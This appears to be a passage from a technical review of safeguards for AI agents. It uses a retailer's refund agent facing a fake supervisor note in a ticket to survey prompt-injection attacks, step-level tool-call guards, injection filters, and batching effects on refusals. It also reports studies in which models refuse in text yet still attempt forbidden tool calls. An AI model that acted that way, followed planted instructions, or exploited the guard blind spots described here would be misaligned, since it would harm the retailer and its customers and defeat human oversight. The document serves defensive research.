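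Two differences may explain why Yue and Yao's probe worked at the end of a prompt, where Kim and colleagues found that the signal had faded. Yue and Yao's probe was meant to detect an instruction aimed at the whole batch, while Kim and colleagues' was meant to detect a single harmful question. Yue and Yao also trained theirs on batches. A probe trained on batches with one harmful question might do better than Kim and colleagues' probe, but neither paper tested that.

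The surest way to prevent interference between tickets is to give each one its own prompt. The model then processes more text, and the increase depends mainly on the length of the shared instructions. With 1,000 words of instructions and 200-word tickets, the model processes 1,200 words per ticket in separate prompts and 250 in batches of 20, so batching saves 79%. If a retailer's instructions are 100 words long, the figures are 300 and 205, and batching saves only 32%.

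### Why rounding depends on other users' requests

Requests that a server computes together can affect each other through rounding. Computers round most fractions to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with numbers rounded to three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 1,000 to that gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

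A language model adds up thousands of numbers at each stage of its computation. The small programs that do this on a graphics processor, known as kernels, choose an order that keeps the hardware busy:

1. When the batch is large, each processor core can calculate whole sums for one part of the batch.
2. When the batch is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel may split one sum between several cores.
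3. The cores add their parts separately, and the kernel then combines the partial results.

Splitting a sum into parts changes the order of addition. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from a kernel's code in which the batch size determines the number of parts. The batch size in turn depends on how many other people are using the server.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, a customer can get different answers to the same request because the server processes it alongside different requests each time. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers. The lab argues that the random order in which parallel cores finish their work, a common explanation for the variation, rarely matters when a model generates text. It repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results each time.

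The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change a whole reply because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. This can happen even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Suppose the two highest-scoring ways to start a reply are "Sorry", scoring 12.001, and "Sure", scoring 12.000. A rounding difference of 0.002 could reverse their order, and the rest of the reply would probably follow from the first word. If the scores were 14 and 9, the same difference would not affect which word the model picks.

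Mixture-of-experts models can have another source of variation. Each token passes through only some parts of the network, called experts, and each expert may have limited capacity. According to *DiFR* (2025), the experts that process a token can therefore depend on the other requests in the batch.

Server load can change the text of many replies while changing few final answers. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models the same 1,319 maths problems at three levels of server load. Load alone changed the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's replies on 790 problems but its final answer on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Most changes were therefore in the wording or the steps of a solution. Xin and colleagues didn't test refusals.

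### How often server-side batching changes a refusal

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested refusals directly in four linked studies. Each study compared a model's replies to the same prompt at temperature 0 under different batch conditions. An automated scorer labelled each reply, for example as a refusal or compliance, and a change of label between conditions counted as a "flip". Kadadekar also included general-knowledge and reasoning questions as a control, to see whether batching affected safety more than other behaviour.

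In the initial study, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, labels flipped on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of capability prompts, which suggested that refusals were unusually fragile. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 candidate flips by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In the others, the scorer had reacted to differences such as a reworded refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

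The corrected rate for safety prompts is close to the uncorrected rate for capability prompts. The apparent difference between the two may have come largely from the scorer, since refusals take more varied forms than multiple-choice answers. Only one person reviewed the candidates, so the corrected rate is uncertain.

A larger study of 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to flip more often than capability labels; they flipped 0.94 times as often. Flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and a model's safety training method didn't predict its rate. Reassuringly, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal, while 81 changed the other way.

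The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often batching changed its text at all (a correlation of 0.91). Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a label can't flip unless the text changes. A developer can still use it by counting changed replies automatically and then reviewing refusals more closely on the models that change most.

The third study tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only an effect of at least 4.7 percentage points, nearly 30 times the corrected rate in the initial study. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22% of cases that the requests had run together. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were towards the unsafe reply. That imbalance is a reason to repeat the test with more data, but there are too few cases to estimate a risk.

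In the last study, Kadadekar tested what causes the flips by taking 55 cases whose labels had flipped earlier and running them on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. With the standard kernels, 22 of them (40%) flipped again. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, no labels flipped and the wording of every reply stayed the same. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused these flips. The 40% rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary prompts flip, because Kadadekar had selected the cases for being unstable.

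The kernel test covered three small models, one version of vLLM and one type of graphics processor. Larger models might be more or less stable. Kadadekar recommends first checking the effect of quantisation (storing a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory), because it had a much larger effect in related tests on the same software, and then testing refusals with the live system's batch settings and kernels.

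Kadadekar tested the main models' refusals but not guard models' verdicts. If those verdicts changed at the same rate of 0.16%, 16 of 10,000 prompts like those in the test would get a different verdict. Many of the test prompts were harmful requests, which are more likely to be close to the threshold for refusal than an ordinary complaint about a kettle. The guard's normal errors are likely to be a much bigger problem for the retailer than changes caused by batching.

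### The cost of batch-invariant kernels

vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, both offer batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, as of November 2026, the mode was still in beta and might reduce performance. An operator turns it on with one setting, but it works only on certain hardware and doesn't yet cover every way of splitting a model across several processors.

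Xin and colleagues found that batch-invariant modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard ones, depending on the model, software and workload. Serving programs normally switch between kernels as the batch changes, but two kernels can round the same sum differently even if each is batch-invariant. The batch-invariant modes therefore use one conservative kernel for each operation, which makes them slow. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the faster kernels but fixes the choice between them before the server starts. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard modes. The best choice depends on the traffic, and in one test, settings tuned for a different workload took more than four times as long as the right ones.

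Other researchers avoid special kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, so most kernels divide the work the same way every time. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at normal speed, checks it with a fixed order of addition, and redoes any part that differs. Developers use deterministic generation mostly for debugging and verification because, according to *LLM-42*, other ways to make generation deterministic are slow or need a separate set of kernels.

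For the retailer too, the best use of a batch-invariant mode is probably debugging. If its guard passed ticket 6,204 last night and blocks the same text this morning, the mode can rule out server load as the reason. It also removes one way for a resubmitted ticket to get a different verdict. But it doesn't make the verdict correct, and a guard that misses the note will then miss it every time. A retailer that rents its model can't enable the mode on its own.

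An operator should also check that batch-invariant mode works on its own model. Yang, In and Zhang (*Batch-invariance*, 2025) tested vLLM's initial code for the mode and found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant, although they didn't test the model that vLLM's developers had used. The operator can send a few hundred borderline tickets to the server one at a time, send them again during heavy traffic, and compare the replies character by character.

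## Experiments on checking tool calls before they run

The batching experiments scored what a model or a guard wrote. An agent also makes tool calls, and these can contradict its text. The retailer's agent might write that it can't approve a £500 refund and still call `issue_refund` for £500 in the same run. A check just before the call examines the call itself, regardless of what the agent wrote.

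### Refusing in text and making the call anyway

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on forbidden requests in fields such as finance, employment and pharmaceuticals. Each model had four or five mock tools, and the forbidden action was usually a call that fetched sensitive records. A run counted as a "gap" if the model attempted at least one forbidden call but its final reply refused the request and contained no personal data.

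All six models produced such runs, including 219 even when the system prompt told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool. The experiment's design implies about 4,500 attack runs with that prompt, so the rate would be about 5%.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final reply, after the last tool call, so some models may have fetched and read the records before refusing. When a tool reads data, a late refusal at least keeps the data out of the reply, but it can't prevent a refund that `issue_refund` has already issued.

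In some runs, fixed rules denied the forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Fewer replies leaked data in those runs, but the share of runs with a forbidden attempt didn't measurably change. The scoring makes that almost inevitable, because nothing tells the model about the rules until they deny a call, and by then the run already counts as unsafe. The experiment therefore can't show whether a denial makes a second attempt less likely.

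*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found the same mismatch with 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, models made the tool call on 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action, much as Kim and colleagues found in batches. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in most models.

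Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text doesn't reliably stop it from making harmful tool calls either. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that such training carried over to tool calls in three combinations of model and training method, which kept at least 94.9% of their harmless calls. In other combinations, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools even for harmless requests.

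### One refund, step by step

The first section gave Mou and colleagues' definition of a step-level check in short form. With the step number *t* added, it is

*yₜ* = *f*(*aₜ*, *Hₜ*, *u*, *T*), where *Hₜ* = {(*a*₀, *o*₀), …, (*aₜ*₋₁, *oₜ*₋₁)}.

Here *o* is the result of an earlier action, and the verdict *y* is "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Suppose the agent has read ticket 6,204, looked up the customer and now proposes a refund. The guard receives the following:

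| Input | Content |
|---|---|
| *u*, the user's request | "Work through the queue" |
| *a*₀ and *o*₀ | `read_ticket` for 6204; the complaint about the £40 kettle and the fake note |
| *a*₁ and *o*₁ | `lookup_customer`; an order total of £40 and no earlier refund |
| *a*₂, the proposed action | `issue_refund` for £500 |
| *T*, the tool description | "Refunds an order. Amounts above the order total need an approval on the account." |

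Mou and colleagues trained a guard model called TS-Guard to judge from these inputs whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is connected to an injected instruction, and whether the action is safe. During training, they gave it 1 point for three correct answers and subtracted a third of a point for each mistake.

For this refund, the right answers are "no", because the request is innocent, "yes", because the £500 comes only from the note, and "unsafe", because the account contains no approval. If an employee had typed "refund my cousin £500", the right answers would be "yes", "no" and "unsafe".

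If the agent instead proposes £40 for the cracked kettle, the note is still in *H*, but the refund is legitimate. The guard has to recognise that the note is an attack and that this call doesn't follow it.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Mou and colleagues tested guards on 7,188 steps from recorded runs. The steps came from three existing benchmarks:

- **AgentHarm** has malicious user requests and harmless ones.
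- **Agent Security Bench (ASB)** has injected instructions, and about half of its attack tools have openly malicious names and descriptions.
- **AgentDojo** has injected instructions that misuse ordinary tools such as `send_email`, as in ticket 6,204.

The table gives the share of unsafe steps each guard caught, followed by the share of safe steps it wrongly flagged. The second figure is calculated from the published accuracy, detection rates and step counts. "Controversial" counts as unsafe.

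| Guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 97% / 46% | 94% / 4% | 89% / 7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a guard | 96% / 78% | 60% / 29% | 100% / 62% |
| ShieldAgent-THU, an agent guard | 96% / 91% | 52% / 37% | 97% / 54% |
| Llama Guard 3, a content classifier | 81% / 18% | 15% / 8% | 22% / 4% |
| Qwen3Guard, a content classifier | 85% / 31% | 8% / 3% | 2% / 1% |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe AgentDojo step but also flagged most of the safe ones. According to Mou and colleagues, many guards treat a harmless call as unsafe just because the history contains an injection. Such a guard would block the legitimate £40 refund along with the £500 one.

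TS-Guard did much better on ASB and AgentDojo. Its training data included other parts of ASB, which may have helped on ASB, but nothing from AgentDojo. TS-Guard still wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe AgentHarm steps.

If a developer counts only "unsafe" verdicts as flags, and not "controversial" ones, TS-Guard's false positive rate on AgentDojo falls from 7% to under 1%, but it catches only 53% of unsafe steps instead of 89%.

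### Why content classifiers miss these calls

Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of unsafe steps on AgentHarm but only 22% on AgentDojo. Mou and colleagues gave every guard the history, the tool descriptions and the proposed call, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

A more likely explanation is that content classifiers are meant to detect harmful subject matter. An AgentHarm request often states the harm openly, but a refund call is worded the same way whether or not anyone authorised it. If two customers each ask for £40 back and one has already had a refund, the two calls look alike. The repeat refund does its harm in the retailer's accounts, and the guard can detect it only by connecting the call with the earlier refund.

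A second test supports this explanation. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their own guard, also called StepGuard, and others on steps from AgentHarm and AgentDojo, leaving out the controversial ones. On the AgentHarm steps, Llama Guard 3 was 82% accurate, StepGuard 74% and GPT-5.4 69%. On the AgentDojo steps, StepGuard was 96% accurate, while Qwen3Guard correctly flagged none of the unsafe ones.

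A content classifier therefore remains useful for checking user requests. One guard can also combine the two abilities. When Zheng and colleagues added 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests to StepGuard's training data, its accuracy on the AgentHarm steps rose by 8.3 points, with almost no loss on AgentDojo.

### StepGuard and its mistakes

StepGuard is a small model with 4 billion parameters. To train it, Zheng and colleagues generated runs in which an agent makes one unsafe call, then rewrote each run from that point so that the agent refuses in one version and continues safely in another. Everything before the call is identical, so the guard can't get the right answer by reacting to a suspicious history. Separate harmless runs use the same tools, so it can't rely on the tool's name either.

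Guards often err mainly in one direction. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, ShieldAgent-THU judged 96% of unsafe steps correctly but only 42% of safe ones, while TS-Guard managed 75% and 94%. Zheng and colleagues therefore adjusted StepGuard's training to favour whichever class it was judging less accurately. Apart from limits on very small and very large gaps, the weight for that class is

1 + λ × (accuracy gap).

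With their setting of λ = 2, a gap of 10 percentage points gives the weaker class a weight of about 1.2.

Adding this weight to the training raised StepGuard's accuracy on safe examples from 75.3% to 78.4% and lowered its accuracy on unsafe ones from 88.3% to 86.4%. The share of AgentDojo tasks that a working agent completed rose more, from 85.3% to 90.7%, while attacks succeeded only 0.3 percentage points more often.

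The next table shows results for each guard on the same agent, which ran on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AgentDyn is a set of longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so the agent can't ignore them all. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate, or for AgentHarm a score for harmful actions, and the second is the share of legitimate tasks completed.

| Guard | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | AgentHarm |
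|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% / 89.7% | 21.2% / 73.3% | 22.8 / 70.9% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% / 90.7% | 9.3% / 66.7% | 3.4 / 52.8% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 18.1% / 85.3% | 20.0% / 70.0% | 1.3 / 18.7% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% / 92.8% | 13.8% / 70.0% | 5.4 / 58.4% |

StepGuard nearly eliminated successful attacks on AgentDojo without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. On AgentHarm, however, the agent completed about a quarter fewer legitimate tasks than it did without a guard.

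Results on recorded steps don't always predict what happens with a live agent. ShieldAgent-THU caught 97% of the unsafe recorded AgentDojo steps in Mou and colleagues' test, but 18.1% of attacks succeeded when it guarded a live agent. The two tests used different agents, and a live agent can try again after ShieldAgent-THU blocks a step.

Zheng and colleagues also sorted StepGuard's 575 mistakes on recorded data by cause. Most came from tests in which it judged a whole run instead of a single step.

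| Harmless, but flagged (307) | Share | Harmful, but missed (268) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 43.6% | Malicious intent | 19.8% |
| Suspicious content that the agent handled safely | 25.7% | Misunderstood or malicious tool | 17.5% |
| Clumsy work mistaken for a safety risk | 20.8% | Breach of authorisation or privacy | 17.5% |
| Authorised external action | 3.3% | Harm spread over several steps | 17.5% |
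| Broad but authorised scope | 1.6% | Injection that depends on context | 16.4% |
| Other | 4.9% | Harmful or false content, and other | 11.2% |

Two causes account for more than two thirds of the false alarms. A retailer would run into both constantly, because refunds are a sensitive action and angry tickets can look suspicious. More training examples of authorised refunds might help. The missed cases have no dominant cause, so no single improvement would remove most of them. A later section covers harm spread over several steps.

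StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per call, about 7% of the total time for an AgentDojo task. On 100 hand-checked runs from an unrelated data set, it missed 12% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a retailer should expect a higher false-alarm rate on its own tickets than on AgentDojo.

### Ending the run, blocking the call or giving feedback

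When a guard flags a call, the code can end the run, block only that call, or tell the agent what was wrong so it can choose another action. On ticket 6,204, ending the run stops the £500 refund but also denies the customer a £40 refund for a kettle that may have arrived cracked. With good feedback, the agent might reject the note and refund the £40.

Mou and colleagues tested two ways of responding to a flagged tool call, using TS-Guard in both cases. LlamaFirewall, an open guardrail system, ended the run at the first flag. TS-Flow, which they developed, passed the guard's analysis to the agent and let it continue. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of legitimate tasks completed. ASB's direct attacks attach the harmful instruction to the user's request, and its indirect attacks place it in a tool result.

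| Test and agent's model | No guard | End the run | Give feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 56.2% / 26.9% | 1.0% / 20.8% | 1.2% / 42.8% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-14B | 17.6% / 42.6% | 1.1% / 36.5% | 1.8% / 42.7% |
| ASB direct, GPT-4o | 82.3% / 12.5% | 5.5% / 2.8% | 6.8% / 18.9% |
| ASB direct, Qwen2.5-14B | 95.3% / 18.8% | 5.8% / 4.0% | 7.3% / 30.0% |
| ASB indirect, GPT-4o | 80.0% / 48.0% | 5.5% / 46.6% | 6.2% / 49.0% |
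| ASB indirect, Qwen2.5-14B | 86.5% / 52.3% | 6.5% / 50.0% | 7.0% / 58.1% |

With feedback, the agent completed more tasks in every test, but slightly more attacks got through. In most tests it also completed more tasks than it did with no guard, probably because an unguarded agent wastes effort on the attacker's task. GPT-4o averaged 3.8 steps per AgentDojo task with feedback, instead of 6.4.

The comparison is imperfect because the LlamaFirewall setup also included a separate input filter, which may have ended some runs that TS-Guard would have allowed.

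The content of the feedback matters too. When Mou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B the safety rating without the analysis, ASB's indirect attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time instead of 7.0%, and the agent completed 52.5% of its tasks instead of 58.1%.

Zheng and colleagues' system is closer to simple blocking, because it stops the call and tells the agent to reconsider without passing on the guard's reasoning. StepGuard's results on AgentDojo show that this approach can also preserve completed tasks. The evidence clearly favours letting the run continue, but it doesn't establish how much the agent should be told, because no experiment here compares all three responses with the same guard and agent.

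Whether a guard ends the run or returns feedback also determines how much a false alarm matters. AgentDojo tasks in Zheng and colleagues' test took about four calls each. If a guard wrongly flags 7% of safe calls and its errors are independent, about a quarter of harmless four-call runs will have at least one false alarm. Ending the run makes all of those tasks fail, while feedback may only require another attempt.

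There is less reason to continue a run when the user is malicious. On AgentHarm's malicious requests, which contain no legitimate task to save, GPT-4o's score for harmful actions was 4.3 when the run ended and 6.0 when it continued with feedback. A detailed explanation might also help a malicious user reword the request.

Feedback can correct ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 tasks in areas such as customer service and finance. Nearly a third of the tasks involved a complication, such as missing data, a tool error or a planted instruction. Before each call ran, three checks looked for wrong arguments, skipped steps (such as proposing a refund before looking up the order) and unnecessary calls. The agent had up to two chances to correct a flagged call before the system blocked it and alerted a person.

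With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed tasks into successes and 2 of 429 successful tasks into failures. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gain, since it should also have made more of the successful tasks fail.

Naik and colleagues report the two spoiled tasks as a false positive rate of 0.5%. That figure isn't comparable with the rates for TS-Guard or StepGuard because it leaves out any call that the checks wrongly flagged if the agent still finished the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the tasks, ran the checks and scored the results, so the scoring may miss the same errors as the checks.

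### Fixed rules or a learned guard

The case for fixed rules is strongest when the limit is exact and the code has the data to check it. A rule such as "no refund above the order total" gives the same result however persuasive the note in the ticket is. Developers can also test such rules thoroughly. Cartagena and Teixeira ran 779 automated tests on the rules that identified forbidden calls, and the rules passed all of them. A list of allowed tools is even simpler. If the overnight agent has no reason to send email, the code can refuse every call to `send_email`.

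A learned guard has an advantage over written rules when no rule covers the situation. For example, it can notice that a customer seeking a refund said in one message that a kettle arrived cracked and in another that it works perfectly, even if the refund rules don't address such contradictions. It may also cope with unfamiliar attacks. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of StepGuard on only two sources of risk, and it was 74.9% accurate on six others, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight.

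*AgentTrust* compares the two approaches on 630 actions, mostly computer commands. Its 170 rules cover actions such as deleting system files or exposing passwords. In the table, a dangerous action counts as missed if the check allows it or only gives a warning.

| Check | Missed dangerous actions | Harmless actions flagged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.03 ms |
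| AgentTrust's rules | 6.4% | 2.1% | 2 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1,271 ms |
| The rules, then DeepSeek-V3 if they don't block | 0.3% | 4.8% | 8.6 ms |

The rules were about 600 times as fast as the language model and raised fewer false alarms, but they missed nearly four times as many dangerous actions. The combination's median delay is low because the rules blocked many of the test actions without using the language model. Checks that did use the language model took about 1.6 seconds, and an ordinary agent would need them for most of its calls.

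This test probably overstates how well the rules work, because AgentTrust's developer also wrote the test actions and added rules after seeing which actions the system had missed. The language model was not adjusted in this way, but it still missed fewer actions.

The rules also depended on code that uncovers disguised commands, such as a deletion command split into pieces. Without that code, the rules missed 15.7% of dangerous actions. The retailer's refund rule compares two numbers and doesn't interpret text, so it doesn't have this weakness and needs very little of the constant maintenance that command-line rules require.

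The approaches work together if the learned guard can only add restrictions. AgentTrust's combined check does this by applying the stricter of the two verdicts, so a guard model fooled by the note can't approve a £500 refund that the rule forbids.

### When the facts change after the check

A check can reach the right verdict and still permit a harmful action if the facts change before the call runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the customer files two tickets about the same £40 kettle and two agents process them at once:

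1. Both agents look up the order and find no earlier refund.
2. Both propose a £40 refund, and a guard checks each call against that history.
3. Both calls pass, because each is correct on the facts the guard received.
4. The retailer pays £80 for a £40 kettle.

Better detection wouldn't help, because both verdicts were correct when the guard gave them. A slow guard makes the problem slightly worse by adding to the time between lookup and payment, and human approval can add hours. If staff or other systems change 1% of orders during an eight-hour night, about 1% of the approvals given at the start of the night will be out of date by morning. At that rate, the chance that an order happens to change during a 0.6-second check is about one in five million. But an attacker who files both tickets can time them to exploit even a short gap.

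The retailer can prevent the double refund by checking again inside the payment function. The database can check that another £40 would keep the amount refunded within the order total, and add it if so, in one indivisible operation. The second refund then fails, however close together the calls arrive. If the check and the payment were separate operations inside the function, the gap between them would be shorter, but both refunds could still go through.

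The agent may also change a call after an employee approves it. If it edits the recipient or attachment of an approved email, the approval no longer applies. The code should store the exact arguments the employee approved, including the contents of any attachment, and block any call that doesn't match them. Approvals should also expire after a set time.

The experiments above don't measure how often these problems occur, because nothing in them can change between the check and the call. TS-Bench uses recorded steps, AgentTrust judges each action separately, and the tools in Guardian Agent Bench return prepared answers. The case for checking again at payment is based on how databases work, which also favours fixed rules for this last check. A database can compare two amounts within the payment operation, but a guard model would delay the payment and still rely on the facts in its prompt.

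## Experiments on checking what tools return

By the time a guard checks a proposed refund, the agent has already read ticket 6,204 and the fake note in it. A retailer can act earlier by checking the ticket after `read_ticket` returns it and before the model reads it, or by building the agent so that the note can't influence which tools the agent calls. Both approaches have stopped all or nearly all of the standard attacks in some tests. They have also kept agents from completing legitimate tasks, ranging from a few in a hundred to all of them.

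### Why a model confuses a ticket with an instruction

A language model receives its prompt as one stream of text, with markers that label each part as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user's messages. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activations reflect those labels. They trained probes on identical passages under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probes to text written like a user's message but labelled as a tool result. The probes gave at most a 20% probability that it was tool text, and mostly classified it as the user's.

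The models had inferred the source of the text from how it sounded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about the source and 70% where they measured the most. The note in ticket 6,204 reads like a supervisor addressing staff, so labeling it as a tool result may offer little protection.

The retailer's code should therefore hold back each tool result until the check finishes. If it adds the ticket to the history first and runs the check alongside the next model call, the model may propose the £500 refund before the check finishes. Deleting the ticket then doesn't remove its influence, because the model may already have written "the supervisor approved £500" in its own reply, which the code will resend at every later step.

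### Counting attacks and completed work

Most of the experiments use AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. Each test pairs a legitimate task, such as paying a bill, with an injected instruction in the data the agent reads. The benchmark checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both checks are needed because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero.

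AgentDojo understates how much some defences reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent can fully plan all but 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks before reading any data, and that the data rarely contains instructions the agent should follow. A defence that ignores every instruction in a tool result therefore does little harm to the agent's performance on AgentDojo.

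The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks that average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. In every task, the agent has to change its plan along the way and follow at least one helpful instruction from a tool. For example, the agent may read on a shop's website that a refund requires a one-time code from the customer's inbox. The attacker's text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an advertisement.

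Faults in the benchmarks can also distort the results. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the task fails whatever the agent does. After they corrected this and some overly strict scoring, GPT-4o with no defence completed 72% of tasks under attack instead of 61%. Agent Security Bench, also used in the previous section, had a larger fault, because it gave the agent the attacker's tools even when the agent hadn't selected them. When they removed that step, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%, so the high rates for unguarded agents in the previous section may be inflated.

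### Classifiers, sanitisers and minimisers

The simplest filter is a classifier that discards any tool result that looks like an injection. On ticket 6,204, it would discard the kettle complaint along with the note. A sanitiser is a language model that rewrites the result without the suspicious instructions, so the agent would ideally receive just the complaint.

A minimiser works in the other direction, removing private information from a call's arguments if the tool doesn't need it. If the agent tried to email three customers' records, the minimiser could remove them from the message. It wouldn't change the £500 refund, because an amount isn't private information.

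Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a sanitiser and a minimiser by prompting ordinary language models, with no extra training. Both received the user's request so they could judge what was relevant. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Injection classifier | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
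| Minimiser | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitiser | 0.0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Minimiser and sanitiser | 0.0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The classifier halved the number of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack. The sanitiser did far better on both task completion and security. Adding the minimiser to the sanitiser reduced task completion by another 16 percentage points and couldn't improve security in this test, because the sanitiser was already stopping every attack.

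Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the sanitiser missed 0.47% of attacks and had no false positives, but the agent's task completion rate was nine percentage points lower with it than without it. Of nine tasks that repeatedly failed, they attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes and two to the sanitiser removing something the agent needed. Those two cases are hard to reconcile with a false positive rate of zero, so the rate probably doesn't count every damaging edit. For a retailer, a better test is whether order numbers, amounts and the customer's account of the problem are still correct after the sanitiser's edits.

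The sanitiser also has to write out a new version of each result. On AgentDojo, the agent and sanitiser together produced 2.7 times as many output tokens as the agent alone, but read about half as many input tokens.

### Open guard models on emails and tables

Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compares ten small open classifiers on 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables that contain injected instructions, and on 11,248 harmless prompts. It reports precision and recall. The false positive rates below are calculated from these and the test set sizes.

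| Classifier | Injected emails caught | Injected tables caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |

Sentinel would be a reasonable choice for emails but almost useless for tables. A retailer's tools might return a ticket as plain text and a customer's order history as a table, so the retailer needs to test a classifier on each format.

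Mozilla.ai recommends PIGuard as the only model that did well on both formats. But with a false positive rate of 26%, it would flag about 2,600 of the retailer's 9,900 harmless tickets. The rate on real tickets could be quite different, because the harmless examples in this test were ordinary prompts, not tool results.

AgentDyn measures more directly how much filtering reduces task completion. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed 53% of AgentDyn's tasks without a filter and 10% with PIGuard. According to Li and colleagues, PIGuard struggles to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. If a classifier wrongly flags 26% of harmless results and its errors are independent, seven such results will all pass only 12% of the time.

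PromptGuard2, Meta's classifier, is more permissive. With it, GPT-4o completed 60% of tasks when there was no attack and 21% under attack, because the filter discards the whole of a flagged result, including any information the agent needed. Attacks still succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 38% without a filter. Li and colleagues didn't test Bhagwatkar and colleagues' sanitiser, which might keep more of the useful text but might also delete a genuine request for a one-time code.

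### Newer models need the filters less

Without any defence, the standard AgentDyn attack worked 37.8% of the time on GPT-4o, 5.0% on GPT-5.1 and 0.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 5's results in a different test, described in the section on arithmetic, suggest that later models may resist the attack even better.

With the PIGuard filter, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without attacks fell from 72% to 13%. Losing most of the agent's work would rarely be worth it to prevent attacks that succeed less than 1% of the time.

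However, Li and colleagues suspect that the newer models' training included this well-known attack, so they compared defences mainly on older models. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences depend on recognising familiar attacks and that models still can't reliably identify the source of a text. If so, a low attack success rate on a public benchmark is weak evidence that a model will resist a planted note with new wording.

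### Removing tools before the agent reads anything

A design-based defence limits what the agent can do after reading the note, so it doesn't have to recognise the note. The simplest version is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. One example is the list of allowed tools that the retailer writes by hand in the previous section.

AgentDojo includes an automatic version, called Tool Filter, in which a model selects the tools based on the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) counted 152 successful attacks on AgentDojo with no defence and 20 with Tool Filter. An attack can still succeed if it uses a tool that the task needs, as the £500 refund does.

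Choosing the tools in advance, as Tool Filter does, works badly when the agent discovers what it needs during the task. If a refund requires a code from an inbox but the request doesn't mention email, the filter may already have removed the tool for reading email. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o completed only 8% of tasks with Tool Filter.

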